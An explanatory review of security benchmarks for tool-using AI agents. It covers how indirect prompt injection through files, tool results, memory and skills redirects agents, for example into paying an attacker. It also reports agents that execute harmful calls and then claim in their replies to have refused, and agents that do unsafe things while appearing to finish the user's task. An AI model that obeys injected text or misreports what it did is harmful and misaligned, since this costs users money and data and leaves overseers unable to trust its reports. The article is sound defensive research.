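# Security benchmarks for AI agents: whether they measure real risk, and whether defences reduce it or relocate it

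## How are AI agents attacked, and how is their security scored?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as an email client, a browser or a command shell. A security benchmark for agents is a set of test cases in which an agent is attacked in an artificial environment and a program records whether the attack worked. Researchers began to build safety benchmarks for agents in 2023, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 of them. These include security benchmarks, which involve an adversary, and some that concern accidents or misaligned goals.

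### The agent loop and borrowed authority

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and writes a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and writes its next call, repeating until it writes a final answer. Many harnesses also store notes or past conversations in a memory that later sessions load.

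Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, trace a single bad input around this loop. The input changes the model's reasoning, and the resulting decision changes a file or a stored memory. The agent later reads that file or memory as part of the state of the world, so the error can persist after the original input is gone.

When someone misleads a chatbot, it produces bad text, and a person still decides whether to act on it. An agent acts directly, using the permissions, accounts and money its user has lent it. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, call this delegated authority. They argue that the main question has shifted from whether someone can get a model to produce unsafe text to whether untrusted content can redirect what the system does. Li and colleagues add that many of these actions are irreversible. A filter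 can block harmful text before anyone reads it, but it can't recall an email or bank transfer that the agent has already sent. Harm also accumulates across steps, so an agent that has followed an attacker's plan for ten tool calls has done more damage than any single output could.

### One poisoned bill

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December bill, which is saved in her documents. The model writes a call to open the file, and the harness opens it and pastes the text into the prompt. The text contains the supplier's name, an amount, an account number and a line added by an outsider, saying that the account details have changed and the payment must go to a new account. The model then writes a payment call with the new account number. The bank's tool accepts the call because it comes from the user's own session and has the right form. The user sees only the model's report that the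 payment succeeded.

This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads while working. The attacker doesn't need to touch the user's computer or type anything to the agent, and only has to get text into something the agent will open. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats the attack as a new case of an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally combine the two into a single input. The model receives the text of the bill together with the request to pay it, and nothing in the format marks which is an instruction and which is data.

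Tests of this weakness are easy to confuse with two other kinds of test. One kind covers what Li and colleagues call direct misuse, where the user is the adversary, and checks whether the agent refuses harmful requests. The other measures an agent's skill at attacking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, for instance, covers 25 real software systems and 40 bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reported flaws), and asks agents to detect, exploit or patch the flaw. The same model can have a high score on BountyBench's exploit tasks, which means it is a capable attacker, and a high attack success rate on an injection benchmark, which means it is vulnerable to attack.

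### What the designers must settle first

Counting successful attacks on the bill-paying agent requires a threat model, which is a statement of what is to be protected, from whom, what that adversary can do, and what counts as a breach. A benchmark fixes all of this in code. In this example, the user's money is to be protected from an outsider who can put text in a bill but cannot alter the agent's software or the user's request. A breach is a payment to the outsider's account.

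The attacker's assumed powers include knowledge, which can change the score. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several wordings of one injection against OpenAI's GPT-4o. With no names in the message, the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names of the model and the user raised this only to 47.7%, while guessing the wrong user name cut it to 23.2%.

The entry channel is the route by which the attacker's content reaches the agent. In the bill example, it is a tool result, the text returned when the agent opens a file. Another channel is the agent's stored memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares injections through these two channels to two kinds of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages. An injection in a tool result resembles "reflected" scripting, in which the planted code acts when a particular request brings it up. An injection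 in memory can affect every session that loads the memory, so it resembles "stored" scripting, in which the code stays on the site and acts on every later visitor.

The last part is the success check, the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. In the bill example, a program can compare the account balances before and after the run. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge the outcome, which scales more easily, but Debenedetti and colleagues object that an injection able to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

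### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that pass the success check. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and researchers measure it with and without an attack. The invented figures below cover two agents, each with ten runs on a clean bill and ten on a poisoned one. In some of the poisoned runs, the agent pays the bill and also sends the attacker a separate payment.

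| Outcome | Ordinary agent | Agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bill: paid correctly | 9 | 0 |
| Clean bill: not paid | 1 | 10 |
| Poisoned bill: paid correctly, attacker gets nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Poisoned bill: paid correctly, attacker also gets money | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned bill: not paid, attacker gets money | 3 | 0 |
| Poisoned bill: not paid, attacker gets nothing | 1 | 10 |

For the ordinary agent:

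- ASR = (1 + 3) / 10 = 40%
- utility without attack = 9 / 10 = 90%
- utility under attack = (5 + 1) / 10 = 60%

The agent that refuses everything has an ASR of 0 / 10 = 0%, which is a perfect security score. Its utility is zero, so nobody would deploy it, but the ASR alone does not show this.

Real defences show milder forms of the same problem. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two defences had the same ASR of 7.5%, but the agent kept a utility of 40% with one, a DeBERTa classifier that flags suspected injections, and 90% with the other, PromptArmor. A design called CaMeL had the lowest ASR in that experiment, 2.5%, with a utility of 27.5%. *SecOPD* (2026) compared ways of training a recent open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to resist injections. Before training, the model had an ASR of 26.7% and completed 92.8% of tasks when no attack was present. Reinforcement learning that penalised the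 model for following injected instructions lowered ASR to 0.7% and utility to 82.5%. Another training method, Meta-SecAlign, left utility at 92.8% with an ASR of 5.5%. Which method is better depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a failed task, and neither ASR nor utility measures that.

Definitions of utility under attack differ on whether a task counts as completed when the attack also succeeds. The sum above counts the fourth row of the table, where the agent pays both the bill and the attacker, as a completed task. Debenedetti and colleagues use a stricter definition, a task solved "without any adversarial side effects", which would give 50%. In *SecOPD*, on tasks set in the messaging service Slack, the untrained model completed 72.4% of user tasks under attack while 67.6% of the attacks succeeded, so at least 40% of the cases must have counted as both a completed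 task and a successful attack.

A flaw in the benchmark can also lower an agent's score. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents a run of AgentDojo's bill-paying task in which the injected text had replaced the details the agent needed to pay, so even a perfectly secure and competent agent would have failed.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for this kind of test. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) presented *InjecAgent* as the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. They searched a list of 330 tools and found 17 that return content an outsider could have written, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. For each of these, they produced one user request and a tool reply with a gap for the attack. The gap had to be in a field that an attacker could really fill, such as the text of a review of a doctor, but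 not the reviewer's name or the star rating. They also produced 62 attacker instructions, each aimed at a different tool. Thirty called for direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 called for stealing data and emailing it out. Pairing every user request with every attacker instruction gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 cases.

GPT-4 drafted much of this material, and about 30% of its attacker instructions lacked a detail the tool required. For example, an instruction to sell 50 units of Bitcoin omitted the currency to sell them for. The researchers corrected these instructions by hand, because an agent that stops to ask for a missing detail has not resisted the attack.

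InjecAgent does not run an environment, but assumes that the agent has already made the right first call and shows it a poisoned reply. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. For data theft, the agent must then also send the stolen data, which GPT-4 makes up. GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the instruction began with a demand to ignore everything earlier. The same opening reduced the success rate against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%.

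These rates leave out malformed replies. If 40 of 100 runs produce malformed replies and 15 end in a successful attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15% over all runs and 25% over the 60 valid ones. Zhan and colleagues preferred to count only valid runs because they thought an agent that cannot produce a proper tool call should get no credit for security.

AgentDojo, which appeared three months later, supplied the missing environment. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated workplaces (an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools that read and change a stored state. The agent must choose which tools to call, sometimes in chains of up to 18 calls, and finish the user's task while exposed to the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the injections as placed in realistic content, such as the body of an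 email, where untrusted text would naturally appear. After each run, one fixed function checks the state to see whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. AgentDojo therefore measures both utility and ASR on the same runs, whereas InjecAgent's main score covers only the attack. The framework also accepts new attacks and defences, because its designers thought a fixed list of attacks would be too easy to defend against.

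At publication AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each goal meets only the user tasks of its own environment:

- Workspace: 40 × 6 = 240
- Slack: 21 × 5 = 105
- Travel: 20 × 7 = 140
- Banking: 16 × 9 = 144

These add up to the 629 security cases of the original paper. The models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack present. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that obeys an injection often fails to complete the attacker's task. One goal in the travel environment required both booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack scored 0%. Some low attack rates therefore reflect an agent's inability to complete the attacker's task rather than resistance to the attack. Researchers can partly check for this in AgentDojo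 by giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request and seeing whether it can carry it out.

AgentDojo remains the suite that researchers reuse most. CAISI's staff repaired faulty tasks, wrote new attacker goals, including the mass theft of a user's files, and released the modified copy as *AgentDojo-Inspect*. According to its public record, the new Workspace goals for data theft have since been added to the original AgentDojo. Workspace now has 14 attacker goals instead of six, which makes 40 × 14 = 560 cases there and 949 in all. *SecOPD* also gives a total of 949 for version 1.2.1.

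A percentage from AgentDojo is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains a test library, Inspect Evals, whose adaptation of *AgentDojo* runs the 1.2.1 tasks with its own agent loop. The adaptation's page compares its results with the original leaderboard's for the same models and the same type of attack. For the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, utility without attack is almost the same, at 69.1% on the leaderboard and 68.8% in the adaptation, but the ASR is 47.7% on the leaderboard and 31.4% in the adaptation. The leaderboard ASR corresponds to 300 successes in the original 629 cases, so at least part of the gap may come from the adaptation's larger set of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ASR is slightly higher in the adaptation, at 8.5% compared with 7.3% on the leaderboard.

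## In what sense is a security benchmark a threat model that can be run?

A security benchmark is an executable threat model in the sense that its designers must turn every part of a threat model into code. Someone writing a threat model can simply note that outsiders may tamper with documents, but a benchmark designer has to choose a document, the text to insert, where to insert it and a value to compare at the end. This precision makes scores repeatable, but each choice also narrows what the score measures.

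### Six parts of the specification

Written as a specification, the attack on the bill-paying agent has six parts.

| Part | The poisoned bill | What fixes it in the code | What a reader must assume if it goes unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | The user's bank balance | The accounts, files and messages loaded before the run | Nothing else within the agent's reach matters |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows the supplier's name and can add one line to the bill | The attack template and the fields it may fill | Real attackers know the same things and can write in the same places |
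| Entry channel | The text returned when the agent opens the file | The function that inserts the attack | Other routes are no easier |
| Budget of attempts | One bill with one wording | The list of attacks and the number of tries per case | The attacker never tries again or learns from a failure |
| Agent configuration | One model with its instructions, tools, harness and defences | The set-up file | The model would do equally well in other software |
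| Success check | The attacker's account has received money | The function that runs after the agent stops | No harm occurred that the function does not look for |

With these values, the test measures only how often this agent pays an outsider who gets one chance to add a line to a bill. Changing any value changes what the test measures, even though the result is still a single percentage called ASR.

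If the protected asset is the user's address book instead of her money, the attacker wants the agent to send an email rather than a payment, and having the bank ask her to confirm new payees no longer helps. The success check also has to change, because the leak doesn't change any account balance. If the attacker can rewrite the whole bill instead of adding one line, the bill no longer contains the real account number, so the agent has to recognise a forgery, which is a different skill from ignoring an instruction.

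Moving the same line from the bill to the agent's memory tests whether the agent trusts its own notes. The number of attempts allowed also matters, even when nothing else about the attack changes. The ordinary agent in the invented example had an ASR of 40%. If each bill independently had that chance of success, an outsider who sent three bills would have a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of being paid at least once.

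Suppose the developer adds a rule to the harness that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts. The ASR falls to zero, although the model is still as easy to fool. If the success check instead counted any payment call the model wrote to the wrong account as a breach, even if the harness blocked it, the ASR would return to 40%. Checking the bank balance measures the security of the whole product, while checking the model's tool call measures how easily an attacker can mislead the model.

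### Freezing one step of the run

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) chose to test the model. Their benchmark, b3 ("backbone breaker benchmark"), treats an agent as a series of calls to one "backbone" model, *m*. At step *t*, the model receives a context *C*ₜ, which is the prompt as the harness has built it up to that point. It returns an output *O*ₜ, which is text, a tool call or both. The model keeps no memory between calls, so everything that can influence its next output is in the context. A tester with a copy of *C*ₜ can therefore study that step without running the earlier ones.

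A threat snapshot is such a copy combined with an attack. It has two halves:

- The agent state describes the agent and the moment under attack, and includes the full clean context *C*ₜ.
- The threat description gives the attack's category, a function that inserts an attack *a* into *C*ₜ to produce a poisoned context, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted.

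For the poisoned bill, the snapshot would stop just after the harness opened the file. The insertion function would add the attacker's line, and the scoring function would give 1 if the model's next output was a payment to the attacker, so the test needs no working bank. Bazinska and colleagues formally define an attack as exploiting the model if the poisoned context leads to a different output from the clean one. This definition alone would also count a harmless change of wording, so in practice the scoring function determines what counts as harm.

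The benchmark has ten example applications, each at three levels of defence: minimal security instructions, stronger instructions with more harmless data in the context, and a version in which the same model also acts as a judge. To collect attacks on these 30 snapshots, the researchers ran an online game, Gandalf Agent Breaker, with 947 players. The game randomly assigned each player to one of seven models. The players wrote 194,331 unique attacks, and 10,935 of them (5.6%) scored above the game's pass mark of 75 out of 100.

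Bazinska and colleagues then ran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven best for each of the 30 snapshots, 210 in total. These had a mean score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the public dataset. They withheld the strongest attacks to limit misuse and to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the test. Anyone who runs b3 with the public data therefore simulates a much weaker attacker than the one used for the published ranking.

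Each application has 21 selected attacks, and b3 runs all of them at each of its three levels, five times each. That makes 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 outputs per model. The vulnerability score averages the five runs of each attack, then the 21 attacks on each snapshot, then the 30 snapshots:

V(m) = (1/30) Σ over snapshots [ (1/21) Σ over attacks [ (1/5) Σ over runs s ] ]

Here *s* is the score of a single output. Because *s* can take values between 0 and 1, a vulnerability score of 0.34 does not necessarily mean that 34% of attacks succeeded.

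The first version of the paper covered 31 models, and a later version covered 34. In the later version, most models were less vulnerable with reasoning turned on, meaning that they worked through intermediate steps before answering. The exceptions were two of the smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only models above a certain size, and note that their overall result contradicts an earlier study by Zou and colleagues.

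Size made little difference. Without reasoning, larger versions of a model had no significant advantage over smaller ones and occasionally did worse. With reasoning, larger versions had a modest advantage, mostly over the smallest ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked above the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Closed-weight models generally did better than open-weight ones, but the agent configuration complicates the comparison. Companies that sell access to closed models often run extra filters behind the same interface, so the closed models' results may reflect defences that the open models were tested without.

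### Running the whole agent

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent from the user's request to the final state of its environment. It classifies each task by five ways risk can enter and seven kinds of harm, giving 35 possible combinations. The 496 basic tasks include 181 indirect prompt injections, 104 cases of contaminated memory and 110 poisoned skills, which are add-on packages that do something useful but contain malicious code. The remaining tasks are 46 harmful requests from the user and 55 ordinary but ambiguous requests with no attacker.

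AgentCanary's definition of an indirect injection task is close to the specification above:

t = (p, W, D, m, g, u, S)

The formula for a task consists of the user's prompt, the workspace, the data carrying the attack, the attack's wording, the attacker's goal, the type of harm and the expected safe behaviour. A memory task replaces the data carrying the attack with contaminated memory and a trigger, such as a phrase in the user's request that activates a hidden rule. The formula excludes the agent configuration and the number of attempts, so an experimenter can vary them while keeping the task the same.

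Before each run, AgentCanary creates a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) and fills it with the files, emails and accounts that the task needs. The shell and file system are real, while the bank, mail server and other outside services are local stand-ins. Changes persist through all the stages of one task, so something the agent saves in one session can cause harm in a later one. The container records which programs ran, which files changed and what network connections the agent made.

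A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores this record on up to three questions: whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the risk, and whether it completed the legitimate task. For injections, memory and skills, the overall score weights these 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively. The main measure of failure is the unsafe outcome rate, the share of tasks with an outcome safety score of 0.5 or less.

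Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an overall score of 83.9 out of 100, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus with 69.7 and GPT-5.4 with 68.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues chose it because its judgements were the most stable and the closest to human ones in a small internal trial, but without scores from a second judge, they can't rule out that it favoured its own behaviour.

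Averaged across models, the unsafe outcome rate was 9% for indirect injections, 42% for contaminated memory and 62% for poisoned skills. Attacks that planted something in one session and triggered it in a later one reached 51%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the entry channel, because the tasks also differ in their goals and in how well the attacks are made. Wording alone can have a large effect. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an unsafe outcome rate of 7.2% with one injection template and 39.2% with another.

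Extra attempts had a less predictable effect. An attacking model rewrote each of the 46 harmful user requests after seeing how the agent had responded. GPT-5.4's unsafe outcome rate rose from 21.7% to 39.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 32.6% to 19.6%. An attacker who could always return to the original wording should not do worse with more tries, so the fall is probably due to how the test used the rewritten requests, or to chance in a small set of tasks.

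*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Each task has a configuration file with the user's request, the agent's set-up and the sequence of injections. Scripts fill the services with data, and each task's judge checks their final state, for example whether the simulated PayPal processed an unauthorised payment. The benchmark has 2,806 tasks without an attack, 1,998 in which an outsider attacks a well-meaning user's agent, and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker.

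An automated attacker chose where to put each injection, wrote it and tested it on a stand-in agent, such as one built on GPT-5.1, revising it after failures for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept the attacks that succeeded and used them unchanged on every other agent. DTap's attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how often attacks developed against one agent also work on another. An attacker that could practise on the second agent might succeed more often.

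| Agent software and model | ASR, outside attacker | ASR, malicious user | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |

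In Chen and colleagues' results, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Code against outside attackers, although they describe Claude Code as the most robust under both threat models.

The two GPT-5.2 rows differ only in the harness. Moving the model from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the ASR by 11.1 percentage points for outside attackers and 20.2 for malicious users, while task completion fell by two points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harness plays the dominant role for most agents. The table only partly supports this, since replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw cut the ASR for outside attackers by 17.9 points, more than the change of harness did. Still, an ASR reported with only the model's name omits the harness, which can change the result substantially.

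DTap also found large differences in attack success between entry channels. With Gemini 3 Pro, attacks through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time, attacks through tools 63.4% and attacks through content in the environment, such as emails, 26.7%. Claude Code's rates were closer together, at 27.8%, 31.4% and 19.7% in the same order. This broadly agrees with AgentCanary, in that agents tend to resist attacks in the content they read more than attacks through the tools and skills they have been given.

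### What each approach can miss

A frozen step gives every model the same context, so differences in the results come from the model and any filters its provider adds. It also takes little time or money to repeat. Bazinska and colleagues could concentrate on finding strong attacks because they did not have to build ten working applications. DTap, by comparison, took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model usage fees.

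Testing a frozen step does not show whether the agent would have reached it or what would have happened next. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that b3 cannot estimate how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. They argue that a longer attack can be represented as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attacker needs. This works if each snapshot contains the context that the earlier steps would have produced. For example, if three steps each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases only if success at one step does not affect the chances at the next. An agent that has already accepted a false story may be much easier to mislead again.

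A full run captures these effects, but its result is harder to explain. An agent may avoid harm because it recognised the attack, because it never opened the poisoned email, or because it could not finish the attacker's task. When an attack by DTap's automated attacker fails, a second judge checks whether the agent saw the injection, and the attacker may then move it somewhere more visible.

The two approaches can also lead to different conclusions about model size. b3 found that size had little effect, but AgentCanary found that the average unsafe outcome rate fell from 54.5% to 48.6% to 43.5% across three increasingly large Qwen3.5 models. Yet in AgentCanary's attacks across several sessions, the smallest of the three had the lowest rate, 61.0%, compared with 67.5% and 62.4%. Whether a larger model is safer seems to depend on the attack, so neither benchmark supports a general rule about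 size.

### Rules that most benchmarks leave unstated

A benchmark decides each case with a success check, which may not be based on a written rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for tool-using agents in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They looked in each benchmark for a policy, meaning a set of requirements for the agent's behaviour, and asked whether someone could check the agent's actions against it.

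| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Only general goals | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

A general goal might tell the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" without explaining what is unsafe. An example of a verifiable rule is the airline policy that an agent cannot help cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) state either no policy or only general goals. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole concern a single domain, where a limited set of tools makes it practical to list what the agent must not do. Developers can enforce many such rules in ordinary code outside the model.

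Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories involve judgement. Even without a stated policy on when payments are allowed, a success check can establish exactly whether money reached the attacker's account. But without that policy, a reader cannot work out how the benchmark would treat a case it doesn't contain, such as a supplier that really has changed banks.

Unstated rules can also conflict. Under one benchmark in the review, an agent must always ask before sharing private information, while under another it must judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct some benchmarks' missing rules from the test data but gave up, partly because tasks within one benchmark contradicted each other. In a benchmark for customer-management agents, the agent was supposed to refuse one question about a sales lead on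 privacy grounds but answer an almost identical one.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A clear rule is of little use if the success check uses the wrong evidence. Suppose the bill-paying agent sends the money to the attacker, then writes that it cannot make the payment because the account looks suspicious. A check based only on the reply would record a successful defence, even though the account balances would show the theft.

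Chen and colleagues found that agents built on OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out the harmful tool call and refused afterwards. They suspect batching is the cause. If the harness encourages the model to issue several calls at once, the model has little chance to consider one call's result before the next runs. Claude Code and OpenClaw make calls one at a time.

In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents which refused an unsafe operation when asked directly would often carry it out as part of what looked like routine engineering work. Refusal of a direct request is therefore weak evidence that an agent will refuse the same operation in another setting. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded from the agent's tool calls, the record of what ran and the changes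 to files, not from its reply. They also separated refusals from runs in which the agent accepted the request but failed to complete it.

An agent can also resist an attack without mentioning it. In AgentCanary's indirect injection tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome safety with every template, but only 13 to 22 for recognising the risk. Li, Wang and colleagues worry that such an agent may be vulnerable to more persistent attacks. But recognising the risk does not guarantee safety. On the same tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than Claude for recognition, from 37 to 62, and had more unsafe outcomes.

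### A threat model is larger than its test cases

The main objection to calling a benchmark an executable threat model is that a threat model also covers attacks nobody has coded. "An outsider who can add a line to a bill" includes every line an outsider could write, but the benchmark contains only the lines its designers thought of, collected or generated. One successful attack shows that the agent does not meet the security requirement, but even a thousand failed attacks don't show that it does, because a different wording might work.

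A benchmark can cover every category of attack and still miss attacks within those categories. Bazinska and colleagues describe their classification of attacks as exhaustive, and their ten applications cover every type of entry and every broad type of goal on their list. But each category contains many possible applications and attacks, and they accept that blind spots may remain, especially as agents acquire new features. AgentCanary's 35 combinations have the same limitation. They help a designer notice a missing type of threat, but a few tasks in a category cannot represent everything an attacker might do there.

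More accurately, a benchmark runs a sample from a threat model, though the word "sample" can mislead. A researcher can use a random sample to estimate the attack success rate in the whole population and the likely error, but the attacks in these benchmarks are not chosen at random. b3 keeps the attacks that scored highest across seven models, and DTap keeps attacks that beat a particular stand-in agent. No one knows the full population of possible attacks, or how often real attackers would use each one.

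The 95% confidence intervals in b3 come from resampling the repeated runs of each attack while keeping the attacks and snapshots fixed. They therefore measure how much a model's score varies when it faces the same 210 attacks again, but not the uncertainty about other attacks.

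## Does a low attack success rate mean low risk?

A low attack success rate (ASR) means low risk only if attacks are rare or do little harm, and if the benchmark's attacks resemble the ones an agent will meet in use. Risk managers usually define risk as likelihood times loss. The ASR covers only one part of the likelihood, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. It doesn't include how often people attempt attacks or how much the victim loses when one succeeds.

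For one type of attack over a given period:

expected loss = N × p × L

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *L* is the average loss from a success. If an agent faces several types of attack, its expected loss is the sum of *N* × *p* × *L* across those types. The figures below are invented.

| | Agent A, answers a public inbox | Agent B, works on internal reports |
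|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month (*N*) | 10,000 | 10 |
| ASR (*p*) | 1% | 20% |
| Average loss (*L*) | $500 | $500 |
| Expected successes per month | 100 | 2 |
| Expected loss per month | $50,000 | $1,000 |

Agent A's ASR is 20 times lower than Agent B's, but its owner loses 50 times as much.

No benchmark can measure *N*, which depends on who wants to attack the agent and how easily they can reach it. A benchmark could help estimate *L*, but few do. Of the 40 safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 12 use ASR or a close variant as their main measure, and only two weight failures by severity. They point out that a benchmark without such weights can score an unnecessary notification the same as $10,000 sent to the wrong account.

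The loss also depends on how soon someone notices. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of harness and model on 328 office-style tasks, each containing one planted risk. The agent did something unsafe in 4,461 of the 6,560 runs, and in 4,344 of those (97.4%) it also delivered the work the user asked for. A user who checked only that work would usually have found nothing missing.

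Comparing agents' ASRs with real incidents would directly test whether ASR tracks risk. If agents with higher ASRs suffered more successful attacks in use, after adjusting for how often they were attacked, ASR would have some predictive value. Li and colleagues list the lack of validation against real incident data as one of the field's weaknesses.

### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 500 attempts it is over 99%.

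The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds depends on how independent the attempts are. If the attacker sends the same message every time and the agent always reacts to it in the same way, the chance stays at 1%. An attacker who varies the wording gets closer to 63%, the chance for fully independent attempts, and one who learns from each failure may exceed it.

To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Few benchmarks are large enough to detect a rate that low. A standard rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. An agent that resisted all 949 cases in the current AgentDojo could therefore have a true rate of 0.32%, which would give 100 attempts a 27% chance of at least one success. Demonstrating a rate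 of 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes. Even then, the limit may not hold in real use, because benchmark attacks are not a random sample of the ones the agent will face.

### Agents that cannot finish the attack

Sampling error is not the only problem, because an attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, with 56 kinds of attack planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no defence. The average ASR in those runs was 19.6% according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks for traces such as stolen files or altered credentials. Most attacks failed, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

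One explanation for a low attack success rate is that the agent isn't capable of carrying out the attacker's goal, as with GPT-4o and AgentDojo's two-part travel goal. The WASP paper, which introduced a benchmark for web agents in 2025, calls this "security by incompetence", a term Li and colleagues adopt. It offers no lasting protection, because developers are trying to make their agents more capable.

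In *Bad Memory*, researchers planted a note in an agent's project files that instructed it to install an outdated software library with known security flaws. OpenAI's Codex software installed the library in none of ten trials with GPT-5.2 and in eight of ten with the newer GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 had not recognised an attack. In one documented case that the benchmark recorded as a failed attack, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace, which gave the instruction more authority, and told the user to install the library.

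More capable models do not always have a higher ASR. In the same study, a planted rule that exposed the user's private login key worked in three of ten trials with GPT-5.2 and in none with GPT-5.5. In INFUSE, one of the weakest models, Llama-3.2-3B, completed 17.5% of its tasks without an attack but had an ASR of 29.9%, the third highest of the 19 models. Many of INFUSE's attacks need only one or two commands, so a model too weak to complete the user's task can still carry out the attack.

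The test set-up can also keep an agent from completing an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2% as scored by the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short. Under the automatic checks, its rate was 11.4%, more than three times as high.

### Attacks the agent never reads

An injection in the tenth file has no effect if the agent stops reading after the second. Rashidi (2026) measured this effect in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, using 20 scenarios that each had a normal task requiring three tool calls. Rashidi placed the same kind of injection at five positions, or depths, from the result of the first call to the result of a fifth, and ran each scenario once at each depth with GPT-4o-mini. Rashidi then classified the failed attacks by whether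 the agent had made enough calls to reach the injection.

| Depth | Followed the injection | Reached it but did not follow | Stopped before reaching it | ASR, all runs | ASR, runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

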